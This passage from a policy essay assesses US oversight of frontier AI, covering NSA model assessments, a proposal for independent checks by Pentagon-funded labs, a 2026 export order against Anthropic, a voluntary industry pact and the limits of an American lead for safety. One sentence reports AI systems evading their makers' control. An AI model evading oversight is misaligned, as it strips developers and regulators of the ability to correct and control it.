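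Even experts make mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch an error. It proposes that research centres that already work for the Pentagon, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Their checks would answer much of the criticism without making the tests public.

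The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the strongest example of the legal power behind a security approach. No other federal measure had forced a company to withdraw a leading model within hours. But Commerce was using export law, so it had to treat weak safeguards as a problem of foreign access. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* suggests that officials had China in mind. Export law would be of little use against a model that was dangerous mainly to Americans using it at home.

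Most of the newer system has no such force. In September, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

Supporters have a stronger argument about continuity. Government testing for dangerous capabilities began under Biden and continued under Trump, even though Trump revoked most of Biden's other AI policy. The chip rules aimed at China also survived. A centre devoted to algorithmic discrimination probably would not have lasted as long under Trump. The drawback was that the public learned less about the test results, and officials decided which dangers to test for.

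The most ambitious reply to the critics is that an American lead allows time for safety work. If Chinese developers are far behind, American companies can delay a release to fix a problem without giving a rival the advantage. The voluntary 30-day access period is a modest example, because it lets officials examine a model's hacking abilities and warn the operators of vulnerable networks.

The lead may be too short for much more than that. Khanna cites estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones. American companies also compete with each other, so Anthropic could not safely use a lead over China to be more cautious if it expected OpenAI to keep going. To use the lead as time for safety, the government would have to make all the American companies slow down together, which the voluntary system does not do.
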